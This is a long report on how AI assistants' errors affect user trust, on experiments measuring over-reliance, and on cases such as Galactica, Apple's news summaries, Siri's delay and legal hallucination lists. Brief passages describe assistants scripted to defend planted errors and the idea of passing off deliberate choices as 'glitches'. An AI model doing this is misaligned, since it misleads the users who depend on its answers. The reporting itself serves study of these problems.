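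Studies that include a group given no repair message provide better evidence that these messages can restore trust. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (Klein, Wurm and colleagues, 2026), people built LEGO cars with instructions from a chat assistant that made mistakes. They trusted the assistant significantly more when it told them about its mistakes than when it made no attempt to repair trust. Early messages tended to work better than late ones.

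In a task like this, an early message also has a practical benefit, because a builder who hears about a misplaced brick twenty steps later may have to take the car apart to fix it. Klein and colleagues conclude that communicating failures is important for calibrating trust. Their result supports only part of that conclusion, because higher trust is better calibrated only if people had trusted the assistant too little.

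Konopka and Wiesche (2025), in *Can “AI” Repair Trust?*, found a similar benefit in online customer service. A chatbot either misunderstood 357 participants' requests or failed to understand them at all. Participants trusted the chatbot more when it apologised, explained how it had interpreted the request or offered alternative options than when it made no attempt at repair. Asking the customer for help did not raise trust significantly. A question such as "where did I go wrong?" requires customers to explain again what they want.

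Who corrects the mistake also matters. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with Drew, a friendly bot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction then came from Drew, from a second bot presented as an expert, or from a web page. All three reduced belief in the claim by similar amounts, 2.6 to 3 points on a seven-point scale. People who heard the correction from Drew rated Drew's trustworthiness 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in the other two groups.

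Sen and Lee describe self-correction as the only method that didn't damage Drew's credibility. Their comparison shows that it did less damage than the other two methods, but they report no trust ratings from before the correction and had no group that saw no correction. Self-correction's advantage could also give companies a reason to avoid outside corrections, although users who got an outside correction were just as well informed about spinach.

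### Apologies from software and from human experts

Experiments on apologies for bad numerical advice had less encouraging results. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence* summarises two of them, from a 2026 paper of the same name in *AI & Society*. Participants estimated people's weights or scored their attractiveness, with advice from either an AI or a human expert. The adviser gave some accurate advice, then made an obvious error and offered no apology, a simple apology, or an apology that blamed either the adviser's own limitations or an outside cause.

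The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses 70 kg, receives advice of 80 kg and settles on 78 kg, they have given the advice a weight of 0.8. After an error and an apology, the average weight given to advice fell by 0.45 for AI advisers and 0.34 for human ones. With those drops, the person in this example would settle on 73.5 kg if the adviser were an AI and 74.6 kg if it were human. People were less forgiving of the AI, but the difference here is only about a kilogram.

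In the weight-estimation experiment, a simple apology from the AI didn't significantly restore either people's reliance on its advice or their confidence in it. An apology did raise trust in the customer-service experiment, possibly because a customer knows what she asked for and can see whether the chatbot has now understood. Someone who has received a bad weight estimate can't tell from an apology whether the next estimate will be better.

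Giving a cause for the error helped when people were estimating weights but not when they were judging attractiveness. For weights, blaming an outside cause, such as a lack of similar images in the information fed to the AI, restored more reliance than admitting that the tool had limitations. Other work favors accepting blame. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study of 37 people, participants considered AI agents more intelligent and likeable when they sincerely accepted blame than when they blamed others. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a review of research on robots, cites experiments in which apologies that accepted blame worked better than denials, which were sometimes worse than no attempt to repair trust. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* also describes mixed results, and suggests that an explanation works best when it matches what people expect.

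These studies measured different things, so a company can't use them to choose one wording that always works. It would do better to give the true cause. If the AI failed because it had seen too few similar images, saying so helps people predict where it will fail again. Internal and external causes are also harder to separate in a commercial product, since its developer usually chose the data.

OwnYourAI raises the possibility that a false excuse is sometimes acceptable, for example to keep the user of a navigation aid calm. But the excuse will affect the user's next decision. A driver who believes that a road sign was wrong, when the map was actually at fault, will follow the map at the next junction.

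### Why a harmful choice is harder to repair

An agent can also harm its user by working as its designers intended. It might buy the cheapest flight without telling the user that she can't cancel it, because its designers ranked price above flexibility. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared people's reactions to an agent's harmful choices and to its mistakes. The agent was a virtual soldier or a four-legged robot in a military computer game, and a researcher in the next room controlled it.

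The partner guided 44 students through areas with hidden explosives. During each of two missions, an explosive went off a few metres ahead. On one mission, the partner explained that it had failed to advise the student correctly because its sensor was too weak. On the other, it explained that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Students rated its ability, its benevolence (whether it would act in their interest) and its integrity (whether it was honest and kept to acceptable principles) on a five-point scale.

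| | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistake:** ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| **Choice:** ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the partner described a mistake, its ratings for benevolence and integrity returned almost to their original levels. When it described a choice, benevolence fell further. Ability recovered partly in both cases, and it made no difference whether the partner was a human or a robot. Kox and colleagues did not test a group that received no explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from participants walking on unharmed. But they did so on both missions, so this can't explain why benevolence was 3.8 after the mistake and 2.7 after the choice.

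A plausible reason is that a better sensor would prevent the mistake, but a partner that puts speed first will presumably make the same choice again. Trusting it less is then sensible, and an honest explanation should have that effect. A company that cares only about its ratings therefore has a reason to describe such choices as errors. The traveller with the flight she can't cancel would probably be more forgiving if she were told it was a "glitch" than if she were told that the assistant ranked price above flexibility, but the "glitch" explanation wouldn't help her prepare for her next booking.

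### When trust should recover

Restoring trust helps users only if they would otherwise trust the assistant less than it deserves. Suppose an apology makes people accept an extra 20% of an assistant's answers, right and wrong alike. In the earlier example, a broad assistant was wrong 2% of the time in area A and 25% of the time in area B. For every 1,000 answers in A, users would accept 196 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones. In B, they would accept 150 more right answers and 50 more wrong ones. The apology would do net harm in A only if a wrong answer did more than 49 times as much harm as a right one did good. In B, it would do net harm if a wrong answer did more than 3 times as much.

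If a general-purpose assistant apologizes for a mistake about recipes, users could also trust its advice on drug doses more. A narrow product limits this spillover, and its developer can explain errors more precisely by using the records that answers are checked against.

Users can easily take an apology as evidence of an improvement that never happened. One participant concluded from Drew's correction that "he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", although Drew was following the experiment's script. Pareek and colleagues likewise found that announcing a model update raised trust above its original level, although the AI was no more accurate than in the groups that saw other messages or none. An assistant that regularly caught its own mistakes would deserve more trust. If it were wrong 5% of the time and corrected three in five of those errors before the user acted, only 2% of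 its answers would mislead her. But a single correction is weak evidence that an assistant does this regularly.

*From Apology to Action* (2026) studied language model agents that could choose whether to cooperate with each other, and found that an agent's apology was limited evidence of whether it would cooperate afterwards. The philosophical paper *beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots lack the moral agency a real apology requires, and only echo what people say. Even if that is right, the company behind the chatbot can take responsibility, pay compensation and correct the fault.

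The case for trying to restore trust is strongest when a company has fixed a fault but users remain wary, as participants did in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game. A good message would state the fault, the dates it affected and what has changed. A customer who learns that the assistant gave wrong deadlines for in-store purchases until 3 March can trust newer answers more and recheck the ones she received in February. An apology that only restores her confidence would leave her relying on those old answers.

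### Measuring reliance after the repair

Trust ratings can't distinguish a message that makes users more discerning from one that makes them more trusting in general. The following invented results show the difference:

| After an error | Trust, out of 7 | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 4 | 60% | 30% |
| Apology | 5 | 80% | 50% |
| Specific explanation | 5 | 80% | 20% |

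The apology and the explanation both raise trust by one point and acceptance of right answers by 20 percentage points, but the apology also makes people accept more wrong answers, while the explanation helps them reject more of them. Researchers can detect this difference only if they include wrong answers after the message as well as before it. In the trivia experiment, every answer after the third was correct, so a participant who accepted them all without checking would have looked as sensible as one who checked each answer.

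Ratings and behaviour can also change separately. The experiments on weight estimates found that people reduced their reliance on an apologetic AI more than on an apologetic human, but found no such difference in their stated confidence. Konopka and Wiesche later ran an experiment with 261 people, described in TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair*. Human-like messages and technical explanations restored trust ratings about equally, but more people kept using the chatbot after the technical explanations. Continued use is closer than ratings to what a company wants to know, though it doesn't show whether people had learned which answers to accept.

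Realistic error rates make such tests expensive. If 5% of answers are wrong and each participant sees 20 answers after the repair, only one of them will be wrong on average. To estimate, within 5 percentage points, how often people accept wrong answers, researchers would need about 400 participants for each message. With 68 participants, as in the trivia experiment, the margin would be about 12 points even if everyone saw the same message. Researchers can save money by making the system wrong more often, but people may then become warier than they would be with a real product.

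A test should also continue past a second error. Research cited in *WSM-Aware HRI* found that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as a robot's failures accumulate, and that trust falls more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler repairs. Some participants should receive no ground-truth feedback, because Jones and colleagues found that people learned how reliable an assistant was only when they received it. A message that works well when researchers reveal every right answer might not help someone who never finds out whether the advice about her landlord was correct.

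## Over-reliance and what reduces it

A company can try to repair trust only after a user has discovered an error. Over-reliance causes harm earlier, when the user accepts a wrong answer without checking it. Researchers measure over-reliance by planting errors in an assistant's answers, or using errors the assistant makes on its own, and counting how many people accept the wrong answers.

### Counting accepted errors

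A plain count can mislead, because someone may accept a wrong answer that she would have given anyway. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, dealt with this by having 46 physicians in dermatology answer each question before seeing any advice. The advice came from CORA, an assistant that retrieves medical sources and cites them. The team then looked only at cases where following the advice would change the result:

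over-reliance = right answers given up after wrong advice ÷ right answers that met wrong advice

under-reliance = wrong answers left uncorrected despite right advice ÷ wrong answers that met right advice

The first came to 35% and the second to 36%. Average accuracy still rose from 71% to 83%, because CORA was usually right when it disagreed with a doctor. After seeing its advice, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers. They also turned 23 right answers into wrong ones, which a hospital would miss if it looked only at average accuracy.

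Both formulas work only for questions with a clear right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's answer can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, and that people also ask for advice on relationships and careers. Nearly all the experiments therefore use tasks that researchers can mark, such as quizzes and diagnoses, and provide little evidence about over-reliance when people ask other kinds of questions.

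### How a low error rate hides the problem

Suppose an assistant is wrong on 2% of questions. One employee accepts everything it writes, while another catches three-quarters of its errors and never rejects a right answer. After 1,000 questions, the first has 20 wrong answers (98% right) and the second has 5 (99.5% right). A manager who reviewed 50 answers from each would expect to find one error from the first employee and probably none from the second, too small a difference to tell them apart. If both then move to a task on which the assistant is wrong 20% of the time, the first will be right 80% of the time and the second 95%.

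When errors are rare, people also get little practice in finding them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

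The experiment shows that expertise alone is weak protection against over-reliance. It can't show how much the ten correct suggestions at the start contributed, because all 27 participants saw them first. It also doesn't show what happens when errors are rare, since 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is a high rate for a commercial product.

### Tempting wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) asked people questions that have an obvious but wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first of three experiments, 359 people answered seven questions, and two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot. For each question, the researchers randomly set the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

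Participants with a chatbot consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Participants without a chatbot got 46% of the questions right, while those with one got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% when it was wrong. Those with a chatbot were also more confident (77 on a 100-point scale, compared with 65), although about half of its answers were wrong.

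Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting the machine's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because people without it got more than half the questions wrong, and many of them presumably gave the same tempting answer. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better guide. If it came entirely from the 53% of cases in which people consulted the chatbot, bad advice led them to miss a question they would otherwise have got right in about 27 of every 100 consultations. The experiment also can't establish that people who followed the chatbot had stopped thinking, since some may have read its explanation carefully and found it convincing.

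### Signs of over-reliance during longer tasks

A company may be able to recognise over-reliance from how its customers work, which matters because it can't plant errors in their work to see who catches them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people during three tasks. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers gave the assistant a wrong ranking, 11 errors about the article and 20 about the trip, such as false admission prices, and told it to defend them if anyone objected.

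In the trip task, people who relied heavily on the assistant typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and edited little. Those who relied on it less pasted one to three times, sometimes revised the text, and were more likely to begin by reading the task closely. In the ranking task, these lighter users read the assistant's answer and then ranked the items on their own, while heavy users went back to it for each item. Some heavy users hesitated for a long time before writing to the assistant but still adopted its answer.

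Liu and colleagues hope software could use such signs to intervene only when someone needs it. The evidence is too weak for that so far, because most of the patterns appeared in only one of the three tasks, and the habit of returning to the assistant for every item was seen in a group of seven people. Rapid pasting is also sensible when the answer is good, so a warning based on it would interrupt many people who had done nothing wrong.

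The scoring may have distorted the results as well. For the article and the trip, the team counted the planted errors left in the finished work, so someone who wrote a short summary would seem less reliant than an equally careless person who wrote a long one. The team had also told participants to use the assistant and had set time limits that made this necessary.

### A friendly tone and the decision to check

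Liu's participants had limited time, but people often accept answers even when they are free to look them up. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could click a button to search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. The researchers also varied the chatbot's tone, giving some participants a neutral chatbot and others a warm one that used emojis and began every answer with "Amazing question!"

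Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer. At that ratio, someone who would accept half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about two-thirds of the warm one's. Yazan and colleagues stress this result because the increase in agreement with right answers wasn't statistically significant. But that increase was almost as large and narrowly missed significance, so warmth may make people more likely to agree whether the answer is right or wrong.

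Whether participants checked other sources depended mainly on the person. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere. Visiting more ordinary web pages didn't predict better accuracy, probably because the team had chosen questions on which websites disagree. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more of these tools than usual, so the tools may not be the reason for the higher accuracy.

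The study probably understates over-reliance. To remove careless participants, the team excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes, but an extremely trusting user would behave the same way. Many other people gave up when they learned they had to install the extension.

### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial designed to find out whether training in AI helps physicians avoid over-reliance on a language model. All the physicians had such training and could choose whether to use the model. The trial compared the diagnoses of physicians who received some wrong recommendations from the model with those of physicians who received only correct ones. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*,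 a review, cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias even when a leading model was wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measured how doctors' reliance on a simulated AI varied with their trust in it. The doctors diagnosed a series of 30 artificial patients. For each patient, they gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and stated confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When they disagreed with the AI and it was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When it was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

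Doctors also fail to use good advice, as the second pair of figures illustrates. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. A remedy for over-reliance that made doctors more suspicious of all advice could lead them to ignore more of the good advice.

### Remedies and their side effects

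Evaluating a remedy therefore requires two measurements. The table gives both for a study of payment and feedback, a study of citations, and a study of explanations that depend on the user's trust.

| What changed | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for right answers, with immediate feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 80% → 58% | 12% → 8% |
| A citation that the doctor judged to support the answer (Chanda and colleagues) | 8% → 65% | 66% → 23% |
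| Explanations chosen according to the user's trust (Srinivasan and Thomason) | 56% → 42% | 65% → 44% |

The sizes of the changes can't be compared between rows. Shaw and Nave counted every question on which people consulted the chatbot, while the others counted only disagreements. In the last row, the figures for wrong answers come from moments of high trust, and those for right answers come from moments of low trust.

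**Payment and feedback.** In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for every right answer and learned at once whether they were right. They became better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, but still followed more than half of the wrong answers. Because these participants received both payment and feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Real users usually have a reason to be right already but lack feedback, and an assistant that hasn't detected its own error can't provide it.

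**Sources.** Citations had the most troubling result. Doctors were much more likely to adopt CORA's answer, whether it was right or wrong, when they judged that at least one citation supported it. Following a supported answer was usually reasonable, since CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements where there was a supporting citation and either the doctor or CORA was right. But doctors were right in the other 23, and they gave up their answer in 15 of those.

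The doctors also rejected too much correct advice when they saw no support for it. CORA was still right in 50 of those 75 disagreements, but the doctors took its advice in only 17. The researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves. For instance, a plausible answer may be both more convincing and easier to find a supporting passage for. The study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show whether citations increase over-reliance overall.

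**Stated uncertainty.** In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested hedged AI answers to medical questions that participants could also research elsewhere. Yazan and colleagues report that in this study, looking things up reduced blind agreement, but the hedging didn't prompt people to seek more information. People who had the AI's answers were less accurate overall than those who had none.

Whether hedging helps depends on how well the hedges match the errors. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, the assistant hedges on 20, and users reject half of the answers it hedges on. If the 20 include eight of the wrong answers, users reject four wrong answers and six right ones. If the assistant hedges at random, the 20 will include about two wrong answers, so users will reject one wrong answer and nine right ones. Showing a confidence percentage doesn't guarantee that users will reject wrong answers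 either. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, the AI stated its confidence every time, and people with high trust still accepted many of its mistakes.

An explanation that supports a wrong answer can make it more convincing. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations didn't remove the harm. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore varied the explanation according to users' trust, showing reasons for the AI's answer when trust was below 5 out of 10 and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8.

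The figures in the table come from an experiment with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, and 30 people in each group. For every science question, the software generated ten reasoned answers and recommended the most common one. If the user's trust was high and any of the ten answers differed from the recommendation, the software also displayed the reasoning for the differing answer. This let users see an inconsistency that they would have missed with a single answer. The method can't help when the model makes the same mistake in all ten answers.

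Srinivasan and Thomason found that explanations worked better when people saw them only at moments of very high or very low trust. Always showing doctors reasons for the AI's answer made their decisions worse overall. When users of an overconfident AI always saw reasons against its answer, they did worse at moments of high trust than if they had seen none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may pay less attention to counter-arguments that always appear.

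This would be hard to copy in a commercial assistant, because users don't rate their trust after every answer. The researchers tried to infer trust from the record of each session, but none of their methods scored above 0.5 on a scale where 1 means finding every moment of high or low trust without false alarms. Their participants also worked on only one kind of task. A general-purpose assistant would need separate trust estimates for different subjects, because a user might trust it too much on drug doses and too little on tax.

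**Answering first and forced pauses.** Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos proposed in 2021 that software should make people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. Srinivasan and Thomason cite this work as evidence that the approach reduces over-reliance. Liu and colleagues warn that it also adds mental effort and can cause under-reliance. It does not eliminate over-reliance either, since the doctors in Chanda's study always answered first and still abandoned 35% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong.

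Requiring users to do a task themselves before they see the assistant's answer also removes one of the main reasons to use an assistant, which is to save time. That may be acceptable for a diagnosis, where a second opinion is valuable in itself, but few people would accept it for every spreadsheet formula.

Srinivasan and Thomason made users with high trust wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could decide, which reduced over-reliance and improved the users' decisions. They also showed users with low trust a ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra work. The message didn't help, and a company that used it would be deceiving its customers.

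### Invented citations in court

Court decisions document over-reliance outside the laboratory. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, typically citations of nonexistent cases. The list had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the vendor blog Vaquill. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) estimated 712 at the end of December 2025, so the total roughly tripled in less than ten months.

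The count could have tripled without lawyers becoming more careless, if three times as many filings involved AI and the same share contained invented cases. Judges and opposing lawyers may also have become better at spotting these. To calculate a rate, Charlotin would need to know how many filings used AI, and nobody reports that. His list also leaves out fake citations that no one noticed or that never led to a decision, and it includes some cases in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed.

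Ibrahim and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with a database of 1,339 AI incidents reported between 2015 and 2025. The number of incidents involving over-reliance grew as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of the total. That share is more informative than the raw count, but it still depends on which incidents people choose to report.

The court list is better evidence that people skip checks that are clearly worth making. Confirming that a case exists takes a few minutes in a legal database, and filing an invented one can damage the client's case and the lawyer's career. Under the earlier rule for when to check, even a very low error rate would justify looking the case up. The people on the list evidently thought the chance of an error was close to zero, didn't consider it, or were in too much of a hurry.

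In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, observes that such filings have persisted despite court orders on the use of AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. There might have been many more without these warnings. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a more specific measure, a change to court rules requiring verification that the authorities cited in a filing exist and are cited accurately. A lawyer can comply by looking up each case, whereas a reminder that AI makes mistakes leaves her to decide what to check.

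### General and specific warnings

A line under every reply saying that the assistant can make mistakes is true, but it doesn't help users choose which answers to check, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. A specific warning can help them choose if the developer knows where errors are most common.

In the earlier example, a broad assistant gets 16 of 800 questions wrong in area A and 50 of 200 in area B. A mistake costs $100, and a check costs $4 and always finds any mistake.

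| What users check | Cost of checking | Cost of remaining mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $6,600 | $6,600 |
| Every answer | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Only answers in B | $800 | $1,600 | $2,400 |

A general warning produces the second result at best, and the first if users ignore it. A warning that appears only in B produces the third if users follow it, with a fifth as many checks as the second. But users may then assume that answers without a warning are safe, and miss any of the 16 mistakes in A that they would otherwise have caught.

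Developers of narrow products can more easily warn users about likely errors because they can test one field thoroughly enough to find where errors cluster. A legal research company, for instance, could warn users whenever a question involves more than one jurisdiction, since the products in Vals AI's test did worse on such questions. A shop could add a warning to answers about in-store purchases if its assistant tends to confuse them with online orders.

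A broad assistant could display the same warnings. It could recognise a question about a voting deadline and tell the user to confirm the date with the election office. Finding all the clusters of risky questions across everything people ask is difficult, but a company could begin with the ones that outside audits have already found. Warnings are therefore a weaker reason to narrow a product than they first seem, because a broad product only needs to identify the risky questions and can still answer them.

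A warning can be specific without depending on the subject. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, is a randomised trial of showing doctors the model's baseline accuracy together with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The accuracy figure is a general warning, while the signal is specific to the patient. Because the method combines them, an improvement wouldn't reveal which one had helped. The colours could work in a product of any scope, but only if the model's confidence is lower on the cases it gets wrong. If the signal marks a confident mistake green, a doctor who had doubts about the diagnosis may drop them.

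## What errors have cost companies, and how they changed their products

Users who accept a wrong answer usually bear the consequences themselves. The company behind the assistant loses something only if users leave, investors sell their shares, or a court orders it to pay. If that rarely happens, companies have little commercial reason to make their products narrower or more careful. Several well-known failures since 2022 give some idea of how strong these pressures are and how companies respond.

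### Galactica and ChatGPT

In November 2022, Meta released an online demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists. According to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*, the company said the model could summarise papers, solve maths problems, write encyclopedia articles and annotate molecules. Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, promised that anyone could type in some text and get back a paper "with relevant references, formulas, and everything", according to a passage from *MIT Technology Review* copied by Hasnain (2022).

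Meta's Galactica wrote fluent scientific prose that was often false. According to The Decoder's *Danger to science*, scientists mainly complained that the errors could be gross or as small as a wrong date or reference. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reports that the team paused the demo three days after the launch and offered the models only to researchers who asked for them.

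OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks later. It also invented facts and references, and OpenAI's launch page warned that it sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers. ChatGPT stayed online and became the most widely used assistant.

Warnings can't explain why people reacted differently to ChatGPT and Galactica, because Galactica had them too. Ross Taylor, who worked on Galactica, recalled a year later that the team had planned to share the model "warts and all", with four disclaimers. His account, quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2023), suggests that the promise of scientific use attracted experts who could recognise false references, and that each false reference broke that promise. People who asked ChatGPT for a poem had no such promise to judge it by.

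But Galactica and ChatGPT also differed in how they were made. Taylor said that eight people had built Galactica, far fewer than worked on other language models, and that they had released a base model "without checks". A base model has learned only to predict text. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further, using people's ratings of its replies, to follow instructions and refuse some requests. So ChatGPT was probably a better product as well as a more modestly advertised one, and we can't tell from two launches how much each difference mattered. Meta's promise is a good explanation for the scientists' anger, but a weaker one for why Meta took down the demo after three days.

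Taylor also said that the team had hoped to learn what scientists would ask, but journalists asked about other subjects. Galactica was advertised for a narrow use, but its text box accepted anything.

Meta didn't bring the demo back, and it now competes by offering general models rather than narrower products. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue included one of them, Muse Spark, when it tested models on voting rules.

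### Apple's news summaries

In October 2024, Apple began using a language model for a much smaller task, condensing iPhone notifications into a line or two. In December, the feature turned a BBC story about Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an American insurance executive, into the claim that he had shot himself. It also shortened a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested", as Willison (2024) describes. A third summary, reported in ChannelNews' *Apple's Controversial AI-Powered News Summaries Suspended*, stated that the tennis player Rafael Nadal was Brazilian and had come out as gay, when the story was about a different player.

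The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to remove the feature. In January 2025, Apple paused summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software. It told Silicon Republic (2025) that the summaries would return after improvements. Summaries of other notifications, such as messages, continued.

After a pause of about six months, Apple brought back news summaries in July 2025 in a test version of its next operating system, iOS 26. Users could choose which categories of app to include, and each news summary appeared in italics with a label saying that AI had written it, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). AppleInsider noted that only the news category carried a warning, written in red, that summarising "may change the meaning of the original headlines" and that users should verify the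 information.

That warning was still there in August 2026, according to Pearl (2026), in *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News*. Checking a one-line summary, as the warning requires, defeats the purpose of the feature, because the user has to open the notification and read the headline, which takes as long as it would have without the summary.

The pressure on Apple came mainly from publishers, who were unusually well placed to apply it. The BBC knew what its story said and could see at once that the summary was wrong, whereas a reader who only glanced at her phone might have believed the false headline for days. Publishers also had a reason to complain even if no reader did, because the false claims appeared under their names.

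### Waiting for a better Siri

In June 2024, Apple announced a version of its voice assistant, Siri, that would use personal information from a user's phone and act in their apps. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, later said the company had expected to release it by December, or by spring 2025 at the latest. That spring, Apple postponed the release.

Apple held back Siri's new features because they were unreliable. Siri's chief told an internal meeting that they worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to a report by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman quoted in Willison (2025). At those rates, a user who made five requests a day would see at least one failure on 67% to 87% of days, if failures were independent. Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, gave the same reason in public. According to The Verge, he said that Apple would have had to ship something with "an error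 rate that we felt was unacceptable" and that he would make the same decision again.

Federighi said in Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025) that Apple had two designs for Siri, and that months of work on the first hadn't brought it up to standard. *Apple erklärt*, an article on the German site MacTechNews, adds that the first design attached new abilities to the old Siri. It worked inside the company, but not well enough. Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri during the delay, said that Apple "tore [Siri] to the ground" and rebuilt it (quoted in Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*).

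After postponing the new Siri to make it more reliable, Apple expanded it to almost the entire scope of a general-purpose assistant. In June 2025, Apple executives told Tom's Guide that they didn't want to build a chatbot and preferred to put AI features inside existing apps. A year later, Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, which can answer questions "on virtually any topic", has its own app for conversations, and acts across other apps. Better models may have made this expansion possible, and competition from ChatGPT and Gemini probably made it attractive.

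Apple released Siri AI more carefully. It arrived on 14 September 2026 as a beta that users have to switch on, and they can return to the old assistant, now called Siri Classic. Mendes (2026) reports in *Apple tells Siri AI to clearly refuse requests to summarize URLs* that Apple added a rule during testing telling Siri AI to refuse requests to summarise web links. A clear refusal is better for the user than a summary of a page the assistant hasn't read.

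Reactions to Siri AI have been mixed. Pearl wrote that it was good, "which is a minor miracle". *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now* (Stinson, 2026) collected complaints from Reddit. One user asked for the remaining items on a shopping list and got home to find that Siri AI had left some out. Others said it failed to turn on lights or understand their accents. People with complaints are more likely to post than satisfied users, so the posts can't show whether Siri AI fails less often than the version Apple held back.

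The delay also led to a lawsuit. Buyers of new iPhones accused Apple of advertising Siri features that didn't exist, and in May 2026 it agreed to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing, CTV News reports. The settlement covers about 36 million devices and offers $25 to $95 for each, according to The Next Web. If every owner claimed, the money would come to about $7 per device, so even the $25 minimum is possible only if most owners don't claim.

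The settlement equals a little over five hours of Apple's sales, which were about $416 billion in its 2025 financial year. It concerned the advertising, not the error rate. Apple could have delayed the features just as long and avoided the settlement by keeping them secret until they worked. The lesson for other companies is to be careful about what they announce, which doesn't necessarily make their products more reliable.

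### Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above its search results across the United States. Google promised that they would save people the work of searching. Within days, users were sharing summaries that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a small rock every day. The glue advice came from an old joke on Reddit and the rock advice from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. The model had summarised its sources accurately enough but treated jokes as advice.

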